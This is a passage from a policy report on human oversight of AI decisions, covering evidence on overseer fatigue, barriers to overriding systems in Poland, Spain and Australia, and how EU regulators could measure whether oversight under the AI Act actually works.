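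The pattern across hospitals fits this explanation. Errors rose in the three units that started with the most patients per resident, stayed about the same in two, and fell sharply in the unit that started with the fewest. Charles Czeisler, one of the investigators, says in Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers* that even before the change, residents had four or five patients each at one site and ten at another. In the 2004 trial, the hospital kept the workload constant by adding a fourth resident to each team of three.

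The trial still does not prove that caseload was the cause. When Landrigan and colleagues adjusted for patients per resident, the error rate on the shorter shifts was 46% lower, 26% lower or 32% higher, depending on how they entered caseload in the model. They had not designed the trial to test caseload, and they call this part of their findings exploratory. Doctors on shorter shifts also hand over patients more often, and information can get lost each time. But handovers increased in all six units, and only three got worse.

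Other trials found no difference. FIRST, in surgery, and iCOMPARE, in general medicine, randomly assigned training programmes to strict or flexible limits on hours and found no difference in deaths. Few patients die because of a tired resident's mistake, so a trial that counts deaths can easily miss a change in errors, and Landrigan and colleagues think iCOMPARE was too small to rule one out. A Canadian trial by Parshuram and colleagues, summarised in *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, compared shifts of 12, 16 and 24 hours in intensive care and found no difference in harm to patients. These French guidelines suggest at most four night shifts a month, but the suggestion is based on expert opinion and is mainly meant to prevent burnout.

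Surveys of doctors show much larger benefits. In *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures*, 2,737 first-year residents reported on their work each month. Their odds of reporting a serious error due to fatigue were 3.5 times as high in months with one to four very long shifts as in months with none, and 7.5 times as high with five or more. Zona Medica's *Study finds that limiting resident-physician work hours improved patient safety outcomes* describes surveys from before and after a national 16-hour limit, in which reported errors fell by more than a third. These surveys deserve less weight than the trials that counted errors independently, because doctors who had just worked 28 hours would tend to blame a mistake on tiredness, and much else in hospitals changed between the two sets of surveys.

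Few AI overseers work 24 hours at a stretch, so a comparison of 8-hour and 12-hour shifts is more useful for them. *Doctors' Extended Shifts as Risk to Practitioner and Patient* cites a 2011 review of several industries in which the risk of an accident at around 12 hours was twice the risk at 8. This is a reason for caution about 12-hour shifts, although workplace accidents are a different outcome from missed errors in a file.

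### Reading scans late in a batch or a shift

*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested an inexpensive remedy for tiredness in breast screening. In England, two experts independently read each woman's mammograms. If both grow less attentive towards the end of a batch, they may miss the same cancers. The researchers randomly assigned batches so that the second expert read them either in the same order as the first or in reverse. With reversed orders, at least one reader should have been fairly fresh for every woman. The researchers hoped to find one extra cancer per 2,000 women.

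The trial covered 1.19 million women and found no benefit. The experts detected cancer in 0.88% of women when they read in opposite orders and 0.87% when they read in the same order, and they disagreed about equally often. The typical batch contained only 35 women, or about 40 minutes' work, so there may have been little decline to correct. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues later found no fall in detection over much longer runs in the same data. In 30 of the 46 centres, the software let the second expert look up the first one's decision, which could have hidden a small effect. A deployer with two reviewers could easily reverse the order for one of them, but should not expect this to catch many more errors.

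Errors may become more common late in long shifts. *Fatigue in radiology* describes Ruutiainen and colleagues' study of 8,062 scans that ten residents interpreted on shifts of more than ten hours. Senior doctors made major corrections to 2% of the reports from the last two hours, compared with 1% of earlier ones. Hanna and colleagues analysed 2.9 million examinations and found more major discrepancies on longer shifts, in the later part of shifts and on busier days.

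These results do not contradict the screening trial, since a person can stay accurate for two hours and still be less accurate after ten. But nobody assigned the scans or shifts at random. Harder cases may arrive late in the day, and a radiologist with a backlog may rush at the end whether tired or not. As the finding on busy days illustrates, long hours and heavy workloads tend to occur together, so a simple comparison of early and late work cannot separate their effects.

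### The parole judges

The most famous study of tired decision-makers has this weakness. In 2011 Shai Danziger and colleagues analysed 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges. The judges ruled for the prisoner in about 65% of cases at the start of a session and in almost none at the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a food break. They suggested that judges who have made many decisions fall back on the easiest one, leaving the prisoner where they are.

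Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random. The judges tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. These prisoners won 15% of their cases, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer. Andreas Glöckner later noted that favourable rulings took about seven minutes, while refusals took about five. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will end each session mostly with refusals, and Glöckner's simulations showed that this alone could produce much of the apparent effect.

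Tiredness may still have some effect, but a fall from 65% to almost zero is too large to believe unless the cases came in random order. Lawmakers should not use this study to justify a rule on breaks. A deployer can have software shuffle the queue, which makes it fairly easy to find out whether its own reviewers decide differently before lunch.

### Whether tired people rely more on AI

Accepting an AI's output is usually the easiest decision for the person checking it, so tired overseers may accept more bad outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness among the factors that psychologists have linked to automation bias. But there is very little direct evidence about current AI systems, because most studies of tired people don't involve AI advice and most research on AI advice uses short sessions with rested participants.

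A recent experiment comes close to testing this, but its result suggests the opposite. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants made a series of personal finance decisions with help from an AI, which withheld its advice from some of them on some decisions. Acceptance of the advice declined over the series, even though the advice was always appropriate. The researchers attribute this to the accumulating effort of evaluating the advice.

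Participants who find evaluation tiring can apparently save effort by ignoring the advice. For the recruiter, accepting the ranking is less work, so fatigue, like overload, may have opposite effects in different jobs. No participant had worked a night shift, and the experiment can't show how fatigue affects error detection because the AI never gave bad advice.

### The same work in fewer hours

ROSTERS suggests how a limit on hours could lead overseers to miss more errors. Suppose a recruiter checks 300 applications in a ten-hour day, at two minutes each, and misses 20% of the software's errors in the first eight hours and 30% in the last two, or 22% over the whole day. A new law then limits the day to eight hours, but the manager still expects 300 applications, which leaves 96 seconds for each. If the faster pace raises the miss rate from 20% to more than 22%, the law has made the applicants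 worse off.

That is a small margin. When Elsheikh's cervical screeners sped up, their miss rate rose by more than that.

If the company gives the last 60 applications to a rested colleague instead, the overall miss rate falls to 20%. The company pays for ten hours of checking either way, so the extra cost is mostly for finding and training the colleague. But a law that only limits hours gives the manager no reason to choose this over the faster pace. A limit on hours should therefore come with a duty to keep the time per case at least constant, which an inspector could check by comparing the system's logs from before and after the change.

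### Fixed limits, managed fatigue or labour law

For the recruiter, who works during the day, general labour law probably does enough about fatigue. The recruiter's main problem is the number of applications, and a further limit on hours might make that problem worse. Labour law also already applies, and labour inspectors know how to enforce it. It is weakest where a deployer uses long shifts, since twelve hours of checking can be legal.

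The case for fixed limits is strongest for night work and continuous monitoring. Strong evidence shows that people perform badly at 6 a.m. after a long time awake, and a limit on consecutive nights is easy to check against a roster. The right numbers are uncertain, but controllers' rosters offer a starting point of two or three nights in a row, followed by most of a day's rest. Fixed limits don't account for a newborn baby or a second job, or for the difference in workload between a night with one quiet system and a night with twenty busy ones.

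A managed programme can take account of such differences, so it suits large control rooms that operate all night. It would be a poor substitute for fixed limits where the deployer is small or the regulator has no fatigue specialists, because the deployer would in effect write its own rules. Airlines use both, actively managing fatigue within fixed limits. AI deployers that run large overnight operations could reasonably do the same.

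### A trial that separates hours from workload

The hospital trials don't settle whether shorter hours reduce errors, because caseloads rose when hours were cut. A better trial would vary hours and workload separately. Researchers would randomly assign overseers to eight- or twelve-hour shifts and, within each group, to a normal or faster pace, with the same mix of cases in random order. They would count the AI errors that overseers missed and the correct outputs they overturned, and record how long each overseer had slept. They would need to report results for day and night shifts separately.

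If the eight-hour group caught more errors at the same pace, lawmakers could justify limiting shift length while also protecting workers from being made to work faster. If pace affected error detection but shift length did not, lawmakers should leave hours to labour law and concentrate on caseload. A difference that appeared only at night would support special rules for night work.

A smaller experiment could test how fatigue affects reliance on AI. Researchers could give the same AI advice, wrong in perhaps one case in twenty, to rested people and to people who have had several short nights, then compare how often each group accepts wrong advice and rejects right advice. They should repeat the experiment with a task in which ignoring the advice takes less effort than following it. If tired people chose the easier response in both versions, changing which response is easier might prevent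 more errors than an extra hour of rest.

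## Whether overseers can use their authority to override or stop a system

A rested recruiter who has enough time and spots a bad ranking may still have good reasons not to change it, even if the software has an override button and the company allows its use. For example, accepting a ranking might take one click, while changing it takes five minutes of written justification. A manager might also read the list of changes every month and praise whoever clears the most applications.

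The EDPS adds that overseers may hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. Public bodies in Poland, Spain and Australia have all run systems that staff were formally allowed to overrule but often didn't. None of the three systems relied on machine learning at the time, so they are better evidence about workplaces than about AI.

### Poland's job seekers

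From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres interviewed unemployed people and scored their answers. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, analyses the scoring rules, which a campaign group had obtained through a court case. Each answer to the 24 questions earned between 0 and 8 points. More than 22 points put a person in the second of three profiles, and more than 59 in the third. Women automatically received a point that men did not. About a third of the unemployed were put in the third profile, where they had no right of appeal and job centres offered them very little.

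The counsellors who conducted the interviews could change the profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report that counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of them had done it at least once. To change a profile, a counsellor had to type a justification, and the software warned that it registered every change. The ministry could check those records.

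Counsellors also had little time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes. Writing a five-minute justification would have nearly doubled that time. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff left the result unchanged mainly because they were too busy to examine each case closely. They also worried that a supervisor would hold a change against them if anyone later challenged it. The EDPS notes that some local managers who discouraged changes themselves feared scrutiny from above. A rule that protected counsellors only from their own manager would have left that pressure in place.

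The 0.58% understates counsellors' influence, because they also decided how to put the questions and which answer to tick. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for people whose only problem was that they had no address. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out that the computer system cannot detect this discretion. Job seekers couldn't see it either, since counsellors did not show them the answers. Making the official override laborious may have led counsellors to use their judgment when filling in the answers instead, where nobody could review it.

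*How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as the factors that shape this kind of oversight. A single employer controls only some of them. Outside institutions eventually stopped the profiling. The national audit office found it discriminatory, the constitutional court ruled against its legal basis in 2018, and the government abolished it in 2019.

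### Spain's risk scores

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer more of it. The score helps determine what protection she receives. Officers can raise the risk level by hand, as The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) explains.

The best-known figure about VioGén is that officers leave the score unchanged in 95% of cases. The EDPS attributes it to an external audit, but Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) took the number from a 2014 study. The auditors could not check the number because they had no access to the system's data. The figure is more than a decade old, but The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that a 2024 New York Times investigation also found that police almost always accepted the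 software's decisions.

The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, one of the women concerned. In Madrid in 2022, the software rated her at low risk, the police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband left custody the next day and killed her seven weeks later.

Neither such a case nor the 95% proves that the officers were rubber-stamping. Suppose police change 5 scores in every 100. If the software misjudged 3 of the 100 women, they may have corrected every error. If it misjudged 20, they left at least 15 errors in place. A death after a low score doesn't show that officers missed an error, because some women whose low score was reasonable on the evidence will still be attacked. The Star also reports that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall.

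A low override rate is more informative when combined with other evidence. Polish counsellors overrode their system so rarely that they could have caught most of its errors only if it was wrong in little more than 1% of cases. Yet 44% of local job centres told the government that profiling was useless in their daily work, which is hard to reconcile with a system that is right 99% of the time. There is less evidence from Spain. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports critics' complaint that few police have training in gender-based violence, and Eticas cites a suggestion that officers question the score less when their workload grows.

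Spain responded mainly by changing the system. According to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025), the 2025 protocol removed the lowest category, "no appreciable risk", so the levels now run from low to extreme. The software can no longer produce a "no risk" result for an officer to approve without scrutiny, which helps even where officers never override it.

### Robodebt and the limits of correcting single cases

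Australia's Robodebt scheme used targets that rewarded staff for processing debt notices quickly. It also often estimated what people had earned while on benefits by spreading their annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they had no income and were entitled to support.

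Under Robodebt, a staff member with time to ask for payslips could have corrected an individual notice. But the method was wrong for almost everyone with uneven earnings, so later notices would have had the same fault. Someone needed the authority to stop the scheme, which a right to override individual notices does not include. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor lawful.

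The EDPS argues that staff had the power and understanding to overrule the system, but that targets kept them from doing so. Its account is second-hand, drawn from a teaching case. If the account is right, confirming their authority in the staff handbook would have made little difference.

### What professionals did when nobody stood in their way

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre indicates that overseers may not correct a bad system even when their employers let them, though all three cases might suggest they would. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment, which recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times, and earned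 money according to how well one of the chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task.

A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used both, favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

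The warning made no visible difference, since participants followed the two systems equally often. When the AI clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking its advice.

The advice still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that tendency, and the generic AI turned it into a preference for men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. Participants' stated preferences for certain kinds of applicant also affected their choices, by about the same amount whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI.

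Participants in this experiment faced no pressure from managers or workload, so it comes close to testing discretion by itself. The professionals used their discretion partly to reintroduce their own preferences. This is a serious objection to any rule that merely makes overriding easier, and it is consistent with Green's evidence about judges who overrode risk scores more harshly for Black defendants. However, the participants knew very little about each applicant, whereas a real recruiter can read the application and may have better grounds for disagreeing with the system.

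The researchers then interviewed 13 of the participants and held workshops with them. They saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. A sample of 13 volunteers cannot show how common this attitude is, but it is an ordinary one, and protection from dismissal would not change it. The participants also asked for guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

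### Making overseers answer for their decisions

If overseers defer to the system too easily, an employer could require them to explain their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students in 2000, using a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias than students who did not. In an earlier study, Mosier and colleagues found that telling professional pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful anyway.

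These experiments are old and used cockpit tasks, and the pilots' result is a reason not to expect much from the students' result. They do suggest that what people have to answer for matters. Polish counsellors had to explain changing a profile but not accepting one, and that kind of accountability pushes people towards accepting the machine's output. A deployer that wants considered decisions should ask for reasons for acceptances as well as overrides, perhaps for every override and a random sample of acceptances, and keep the form short.

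### A precedent in the law on platform work

EU law already protects one group of overseers. The Platform Work Directive, (EU) 2024/2831, covers companies such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, which use software to assign jobs, set pay and suspend accounts. Article 10 requires these companies to employ enough people to oversee the effects of such decisions. Those people must have the competence, training and authority they need, expressly including the authority to override automated decisions. The directive protects them from dismissal or its equivalent, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work.

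The words "or its equivalent" seem to cover a contractor whose contract the platform declines to continue. Article 10 also requires the platform to act if oversight reveals a high risk of discrimination. It must take the necessary steps, which may include modifying the system or ceasing to use it. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

Article 26 of the AI Act uses nearly the same words about competence, training and authority, but does not protect overseers from reprisal. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) count the lack of provisions on how organisations arrange oversight among the Act's main weaknesses. The Act does extend EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, so a recruiter who reports the company to an authority is better protected than one who overrides the system by moving applicants up its list.

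Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a government is late, an overseer generally cannot enforce the directive against a private platform, because directives do not by themselves impose duties on private companies. The directive shows that EU legislators found such protection acceptable, but nobody yet knows whether overseers who have it override more often or make better decisions about when to override.

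### Which duties would help

Written authority to halt a system, the "stop-the-line" power in the EDPS checklist, addresses the problem that Robodebt illustrates. Deployers also need a plan for working without the system, because a police force that switches off its risk scores must still protect women that night. A manager who is not responsible for output could have a day to decide whether to resume. Without a fallback and a deadline, few overseers will stop the system, and managers will resent those who do.

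Protection from reprisal is easy to enact but hard to enforce, because an employer that retaliates for an override will usually assign worse shifts or not renew the contract rather than dismiss the overseer. A rule would work better if it required the employer to show that such treatment had another cause. The protection should cover honest overrides that prove wrong, since overseers who are protected only when they are right will avoid overriding in close cases. But it can't exempt overrides from review. Given the Joint Research Centre's results, a deployer has to be able to ask why one recruiter keeps moving men up the list.

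A ban on speed targets for reviewers is easy to check on paper but also easy to evade, because a full queue pressures reviewers to work fast even without a formal target. The ban makes sense only together with adequate staffing. An inspector who looked only for targets about the software would also miss less direct incentives. Polish job centres, for example, received extra money, which they could pay out as bonuses, if more of the people they helped found work. One manager told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that the office had to "pick raisins", meaning choose the clients most likely to succeed.

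A second reviewer seems an obvious safeguard for grave decisions, and the AI Act already requires one for remote biometric identification. The effect depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose a system is wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases, and each reviewer independently catches 70% of the errors and overturns 3% of the correct outputs:

| | Errors missed | Correct outputs overturned | Wrong results |
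|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 150 | 285 | 435 |
| Two, and either can override | 45 | 561 | 606 |
| Two, and both must agree to override | 255 | 9 | 264 |

If either reviewer can override the system, far fewer of its errors get through, but the total number of wrong results rises. Requiring both to agree lowers the total but leaves more than half of the system's errors in place. The biometric rule resembles the middle row because two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which is sensible when a false match can lead to an innocent person's detention. A bank equally concerned about both kinds of mistake might prefer to have the two reviewers discuss their disagreements.

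In practice, reviewers' judgments are not independent, particularly if the second reviewer sees what the first decided. The EDPS considers successive review suitable when there is time to deliberate, but considers separate, simultaneous judgments better at preventing one opinion from influencing the other. With either method, deployers should select cases for a second review by how serious the decision is, because requiring a second signature only for overrides gives reviewers another reason to accept the system's output.

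The EDPS also wants organisations to look for the root causes of failures instead of someone to blame. If a controller misses a critical alert, for example, the EDPS would have the organisation ask why so many alerts had piled up. Organisations can do this and still hold overseers accountable. A company can expect a recruiter to explain how they checked an application without punishing them for an error that a careful person would have made. Overseers who expect punishment will hide mistakes, including ones that would have revealed a fault in the system.

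Gaudeul and colleagues recommend clear guidelines on when to override and regular monitoring of the resulting decisions for bias. The recruiter's guideline might be to override when the application contains relevant facts that the software ignored or misread, but not because a candidate seems a better fit. That would allow an override in the parental-leave case while making it harder to override out of personal preference.

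### How to find out whether protection works

A deployer could test much of this in its own software. It could randomly assign overseers to write reasons only for overrides, for a sample of all decisions, or for none, and give half of each group a speed target. If the cases included known errors, researchers could count the errors overseers corrected and the correct outputs they overturned, and check whether the overrides favoured any group of applicants. If asking for reasons for acceptances as well as overrides led overseers to correct more errors without overturning more correct outputs, lawmakers could adopt a rule that is easy to implement.

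Fear of reprisal is harder to reproduce in an experiment, because participants know they will keep their jobs. The Platform Work Directive may let researchers study it in real workplaces, since large platforms use similar software in many countries and governments put the directive into law at different times. Researchers could compare countries to see whether overseers reverse more suspensions once they have legal protection, and whether independent reviewers agree with those reversals. If legal protection changes nothing, the more likely obstacles are time, incentives and loyalty to the employer, and a ban on reprisals would have little effect without other duties.

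## How regulators could check that oversight works

An inspector visiting the logistics company could confirm in an afternoon that the recruiter has a training certificate, a reasonable roster and written permission to override the ranking. The inspector could not tell whether the recruiter catches bad rankings without knowing which rankings were bad, and usually nobody knows that. A company's paperwork can therefore be in perfect order even if its overseer approves every ranking.

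In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) calls procedure a poor proxy for the ability to overrule a system. Bauer cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, a share nobody could have predicted from their qualifications.

### Fines, logs and impact assessments

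A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, according to the summary in INNOQ's *Article 99*. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a small lender with a turnover of €4 million up to €120,000. The maximum fine for giving an authority false information is lower, at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

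A large fine deters little if the authority can rarely prove the breach. Suppose the bank that needs 20 people to check flagged transactions hires 5 and saves 15 salaries of €50,000, or €750,000 a year. If an authority has a 1 in 50 chance each year of proving that the bank is understaffed, a €15 million fine costs the bank only €300,000 a year on average. The chance would have to exceed 1 in 20 for the average fine to be more than the bank saves.

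Regulators would have to get much of their evidence from the system's logs. Article 26(6), as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires deployers to keep these for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. This duty covers only the system's own logs. CV software may record that it ranked an applicant 140th and that somebody clicked "accept", while the recruiter reads the application in a different program. A regulator would also want to know when the recruiter opened the application and how long it stayed open, but Article 26 does not expressly require deployers to record this.

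Some companies would struggle to produce even the basic logs. Sharma, in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, draws on assessments of about a dozen deployers. Sharma reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't show that these cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. Many offer an organisational chart as evidence of oversight. Sharma would rather see a named reviewer, that person's authority, the events that should trigger an intervention, an escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Sharma is a consultant in this field and a dozen organisations are not a representative sample, but an inspector could use the list, whose last item comes closest to evidence of performance.

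Some deployers must also write a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a system listed in Annex III. *Article 27*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems, but exempts AI in critical infrastructure. A public job centre or a bank that scores borrowers would have to write an assessment, but the logistics company would not.

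The fundamental rights impact assessment must describe how the deployer carries out human oversight in line with the instructions for use, and what the deployer will do if the risks materialise. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, a deployer may reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case but must update it when circumstances change. The duty applies from 2 December 2027. On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for the assessment with *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, which invites comments until 15 January 2027. The draft follows the structure of Article 27(1). Once it is final, deployers will have to use it and notify the enforcing authority of the results.

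In its assessment, a deployer could commit to a number of overseers, a time per case and a date for testing the overseers, and an inspector could later compare these commitments with the logs. The Commission could make the questionnaire much more useful by asking for these figures. The assessment can't include how many errors the overseers caught, because it is written before the system goes into use. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a vendor's summary, does not list Article 27 among the duties with the €15 million maximum fine, so the penalty for skipping the assessment may depend on national law.

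ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, notes that when authorities identify risks to fundamental rights, they must inform and cooperate with the bodies that protect those rights. It also refers to testing under Article 77(3). If such a test examined only the software, it would not reveal that a recruiter has 24 seconds per application.

### Checklists and tests

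*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes possible audits ranging from simple checklists to experiments. The logistics company could complete three of the sample checklist items in a morning: whether somebody has told the overseer about over-reliance, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button.

In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded how many faulty outputs the overseers detected and whether they overrode them correctly. Researchers could also compare different arrangements, such as two ways of explaining the system's output. Such experiments would measure what the law is meant to achieve, but running them requires training in psychology or a related field. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and it is unclear whether a deployer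 should repeat the test after each software update or change of staff.

The paper suggests combining the two by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. That trigger seems too weak, because a deployer whose staff approve everything can still get a clear result on the checklist. An authority would do better to order experiments where errors cause serious harm or the logs look unusual.

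The paper warns that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, particularly if the deployer only has to justify it afterwards. After a complaint, for example, the logistics company could claim that its recruiters were always meant to check only the top 20 applicants. The draft European standard prEN 18229-3 has a clause on testing for automation bias, which may eventually limit such excuses.

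### Why one decision proves little

Suppose the software ranks a strong applicant 140th and the recruiter does not change the ranking. The recruiter may have followed the ranking without thinking, or read the application and made the same mistake independently.

Suppose there are 100 such applicants. Recruiters who don't see the ranking judge 80 correctly, and those who see it judge 55 correctly. The ranking accounts for 25 of the second group's 45 mistakes, but there may be no way to tell from an individual file whether it is one of the 25. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore think a single decision will rarely prove automation bias. Repeating the work as an experiment after a complaint would probably cost too much and take too long. A standard test of susceptibility might be cheaper, but none exists yet. Psychologists still dispute how well the Implicit Association Test, the best-known test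 of unconscious prejudice, predicts behaviour, so a court might give little weight to a similar test for automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who would examine what overseers had learned about automation bias and check the time stamps of their decisions for signs of inattention. The EU's Court of Justice does little fact-finding of its own. In scientifically uncertain cases, it has considered the experts' credentials and whether they work for public or private institutions. A deployer with poor records might benefit, since the experts would have little to examine.

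EU law has dealt with a similar problem for defective products. Bauer describes how the new Product Liability Directive lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states must transpose the directive by 9 December 2026, but it covers products rather than understaffed oversight. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025 and has not replaced it.

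Sometimes people can't agree on whether there was an error. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the promised 80%, but the deployer may still judge the selection fair. One more interview for a woman would remove the difference. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such ratios, so an overseer who left the list unchanged did not clearly miss an error.

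Data-protection law can also be used to challenge nominal oversight. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In its *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores, the Court of Justice asked whether the final decision depended decisively on the score, even if a person could decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a deployer could comply with the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. An authority can more easily measure how closely decisions follow scores than establish what an overseer was aware of. However, close agreement does not prove that oversight is nominal, because a careful reviewer of an accurate system will also agree with it nearly every time.

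### Bauer's model of promises to pay

Bauer looks to contract law for a way around the problem of proof. A firm sells AI-assisted expert work and claims that its staff can step in when the AI fails. Clients can't see whether this is true, and the staff's skills may decline unnoticed while the AI performs well. The firm can back its claim by promising to pay the client if the work fails. This promise costs less for a firm whose staff catch failures, so clients can use it to tell good firms from bad ones. The "penalty" in the model is this contract clause, not a regulator's fine, and courts might not enforce it.

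To compensate clients for failures they can't prove, the firm has to promise more than the work is worth:

payment ≥ value of the work ÷ probability of proving a failure

If the work is worth €100,000 and clients can prove half of all failures, the firm must promise at least €200,000. Clients can prove fewer failures if the AI that checks the work uses the same underlying model as the AI that produced it, because both tend to make the same mistakes. If clients can prove only 40% of failures, the minimum rises to €250,000. But the promise is worthless if it exceeds what the firm can pay or what a court will enforce.

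English courts strike out a penalty clause only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Bauer supposes that keeping capable people in reserve could count as such an interest, but only if clients could obtain that capability through contracts of this kind. Clients would pay for it only if courts enforced the promises. Courts and clients can therefore come to expect either a high level of enforcement or plain compensation for the loss. Bauer calculates that the tipping point between the two in England is 1.77 times the loss. If insurers withdraw cover for long enough, firms can no longer back large promises, and expectations may fall below that point and stay there even after the insurance returns.

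Bauer has proved the core of this argument with a proof checker, but the proof does not test the assumptions about courts and markets. Bauer calibrated the figures from legal sources rather than estimating them from data. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised this interest, and the model assumes that firms always promise the largest amount that courts might enforce. The paper discloses that Bauer runs a compliance consultancy and publishes a book that draws on this research. The main limitation for human oversight is that a rejected applicant has no contract with the logistics company, so such promises would mostly protect business clients.

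The harder a breach is to prove, the larger the fine must be to have the same deterrent effect. The AI Act caps its fines, so once fines reach the cap, authorities can increase deterrence only by improving their chances of proving a breach.

### Four measures and how they mislead

*Time per decision* is the easiest measure to collect. An authority should look at the whole distribution rather than just the average, since a recruiter who spends 5 seconds on half the applications and 115 seconds on the rest still averages a minute. Even then, a short time may reflect an easy case, and a long one may mean that the recruiter took a break. An employer who expects an inspection can also inflate the times by telling staff to leave each file open for a minute.

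The VioGén case showed that the *override rate* means little unless the authority also knows how often the system is wrong. If a regulator treated a low rate as suspicious, managers could set a quota of overrides, and recruiters could meet it with trivial changes, such as swapping the applicants ranked 87th and 88th.

Reviewers can agree often without catching errors. Two recruiters who accept every ranking agree on every case and catch no errors. Even if each overrode a random 5% of rankings, they would agree on about 90% of cases by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistical measure that corrects for chance agreement, would be close to zero in that case. The deployer can also raise agreement by showing the second reviewer the first one's decision. Agreement is more informative if the two work independently and somebody studies their disagreements.

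*Inserted test errors* measure most directly whether overseers catch errors, because the deployer knows the right answer. Airports use them in X-ray scans, and the EDPS checklist recommends them. The results can still be misleading if the test errors are easier to spot than real ones or if colleagues warn each other about them. The deployer also has to report how many correct outputs its overseers overturned. An authority could make cheating harder by having an outside body write the test cases and choose when they appear.

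These measures are more convincing together than separately. If a recruiter decides most cases in under ten seconds, almost never overrides the system and misses most of the inserted errors, the company will find it hard to argue that its oversight works.

### How many test errors are enough

If a reviewer catches 8 of 10 inserted errors, the score is 80%, but with so few errors it depends heavily on luck. The 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100, runs from 49% to 94%, so the reviewer could be missing very few errors or about half of them.

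The table shows how the interval narrows with more errors. The last column gives the time a reviewer needs to encounter that many natural errors if they review 100 cases a day and 1% are wrong.

| Errors in the test | Errors caught | 95% interval | Working days to meet as many natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49–94% | 10 |
| 50 | 40 | 67–89% | 50 |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% | 100 |
| 400 | 320 | 76–84% | 400 |

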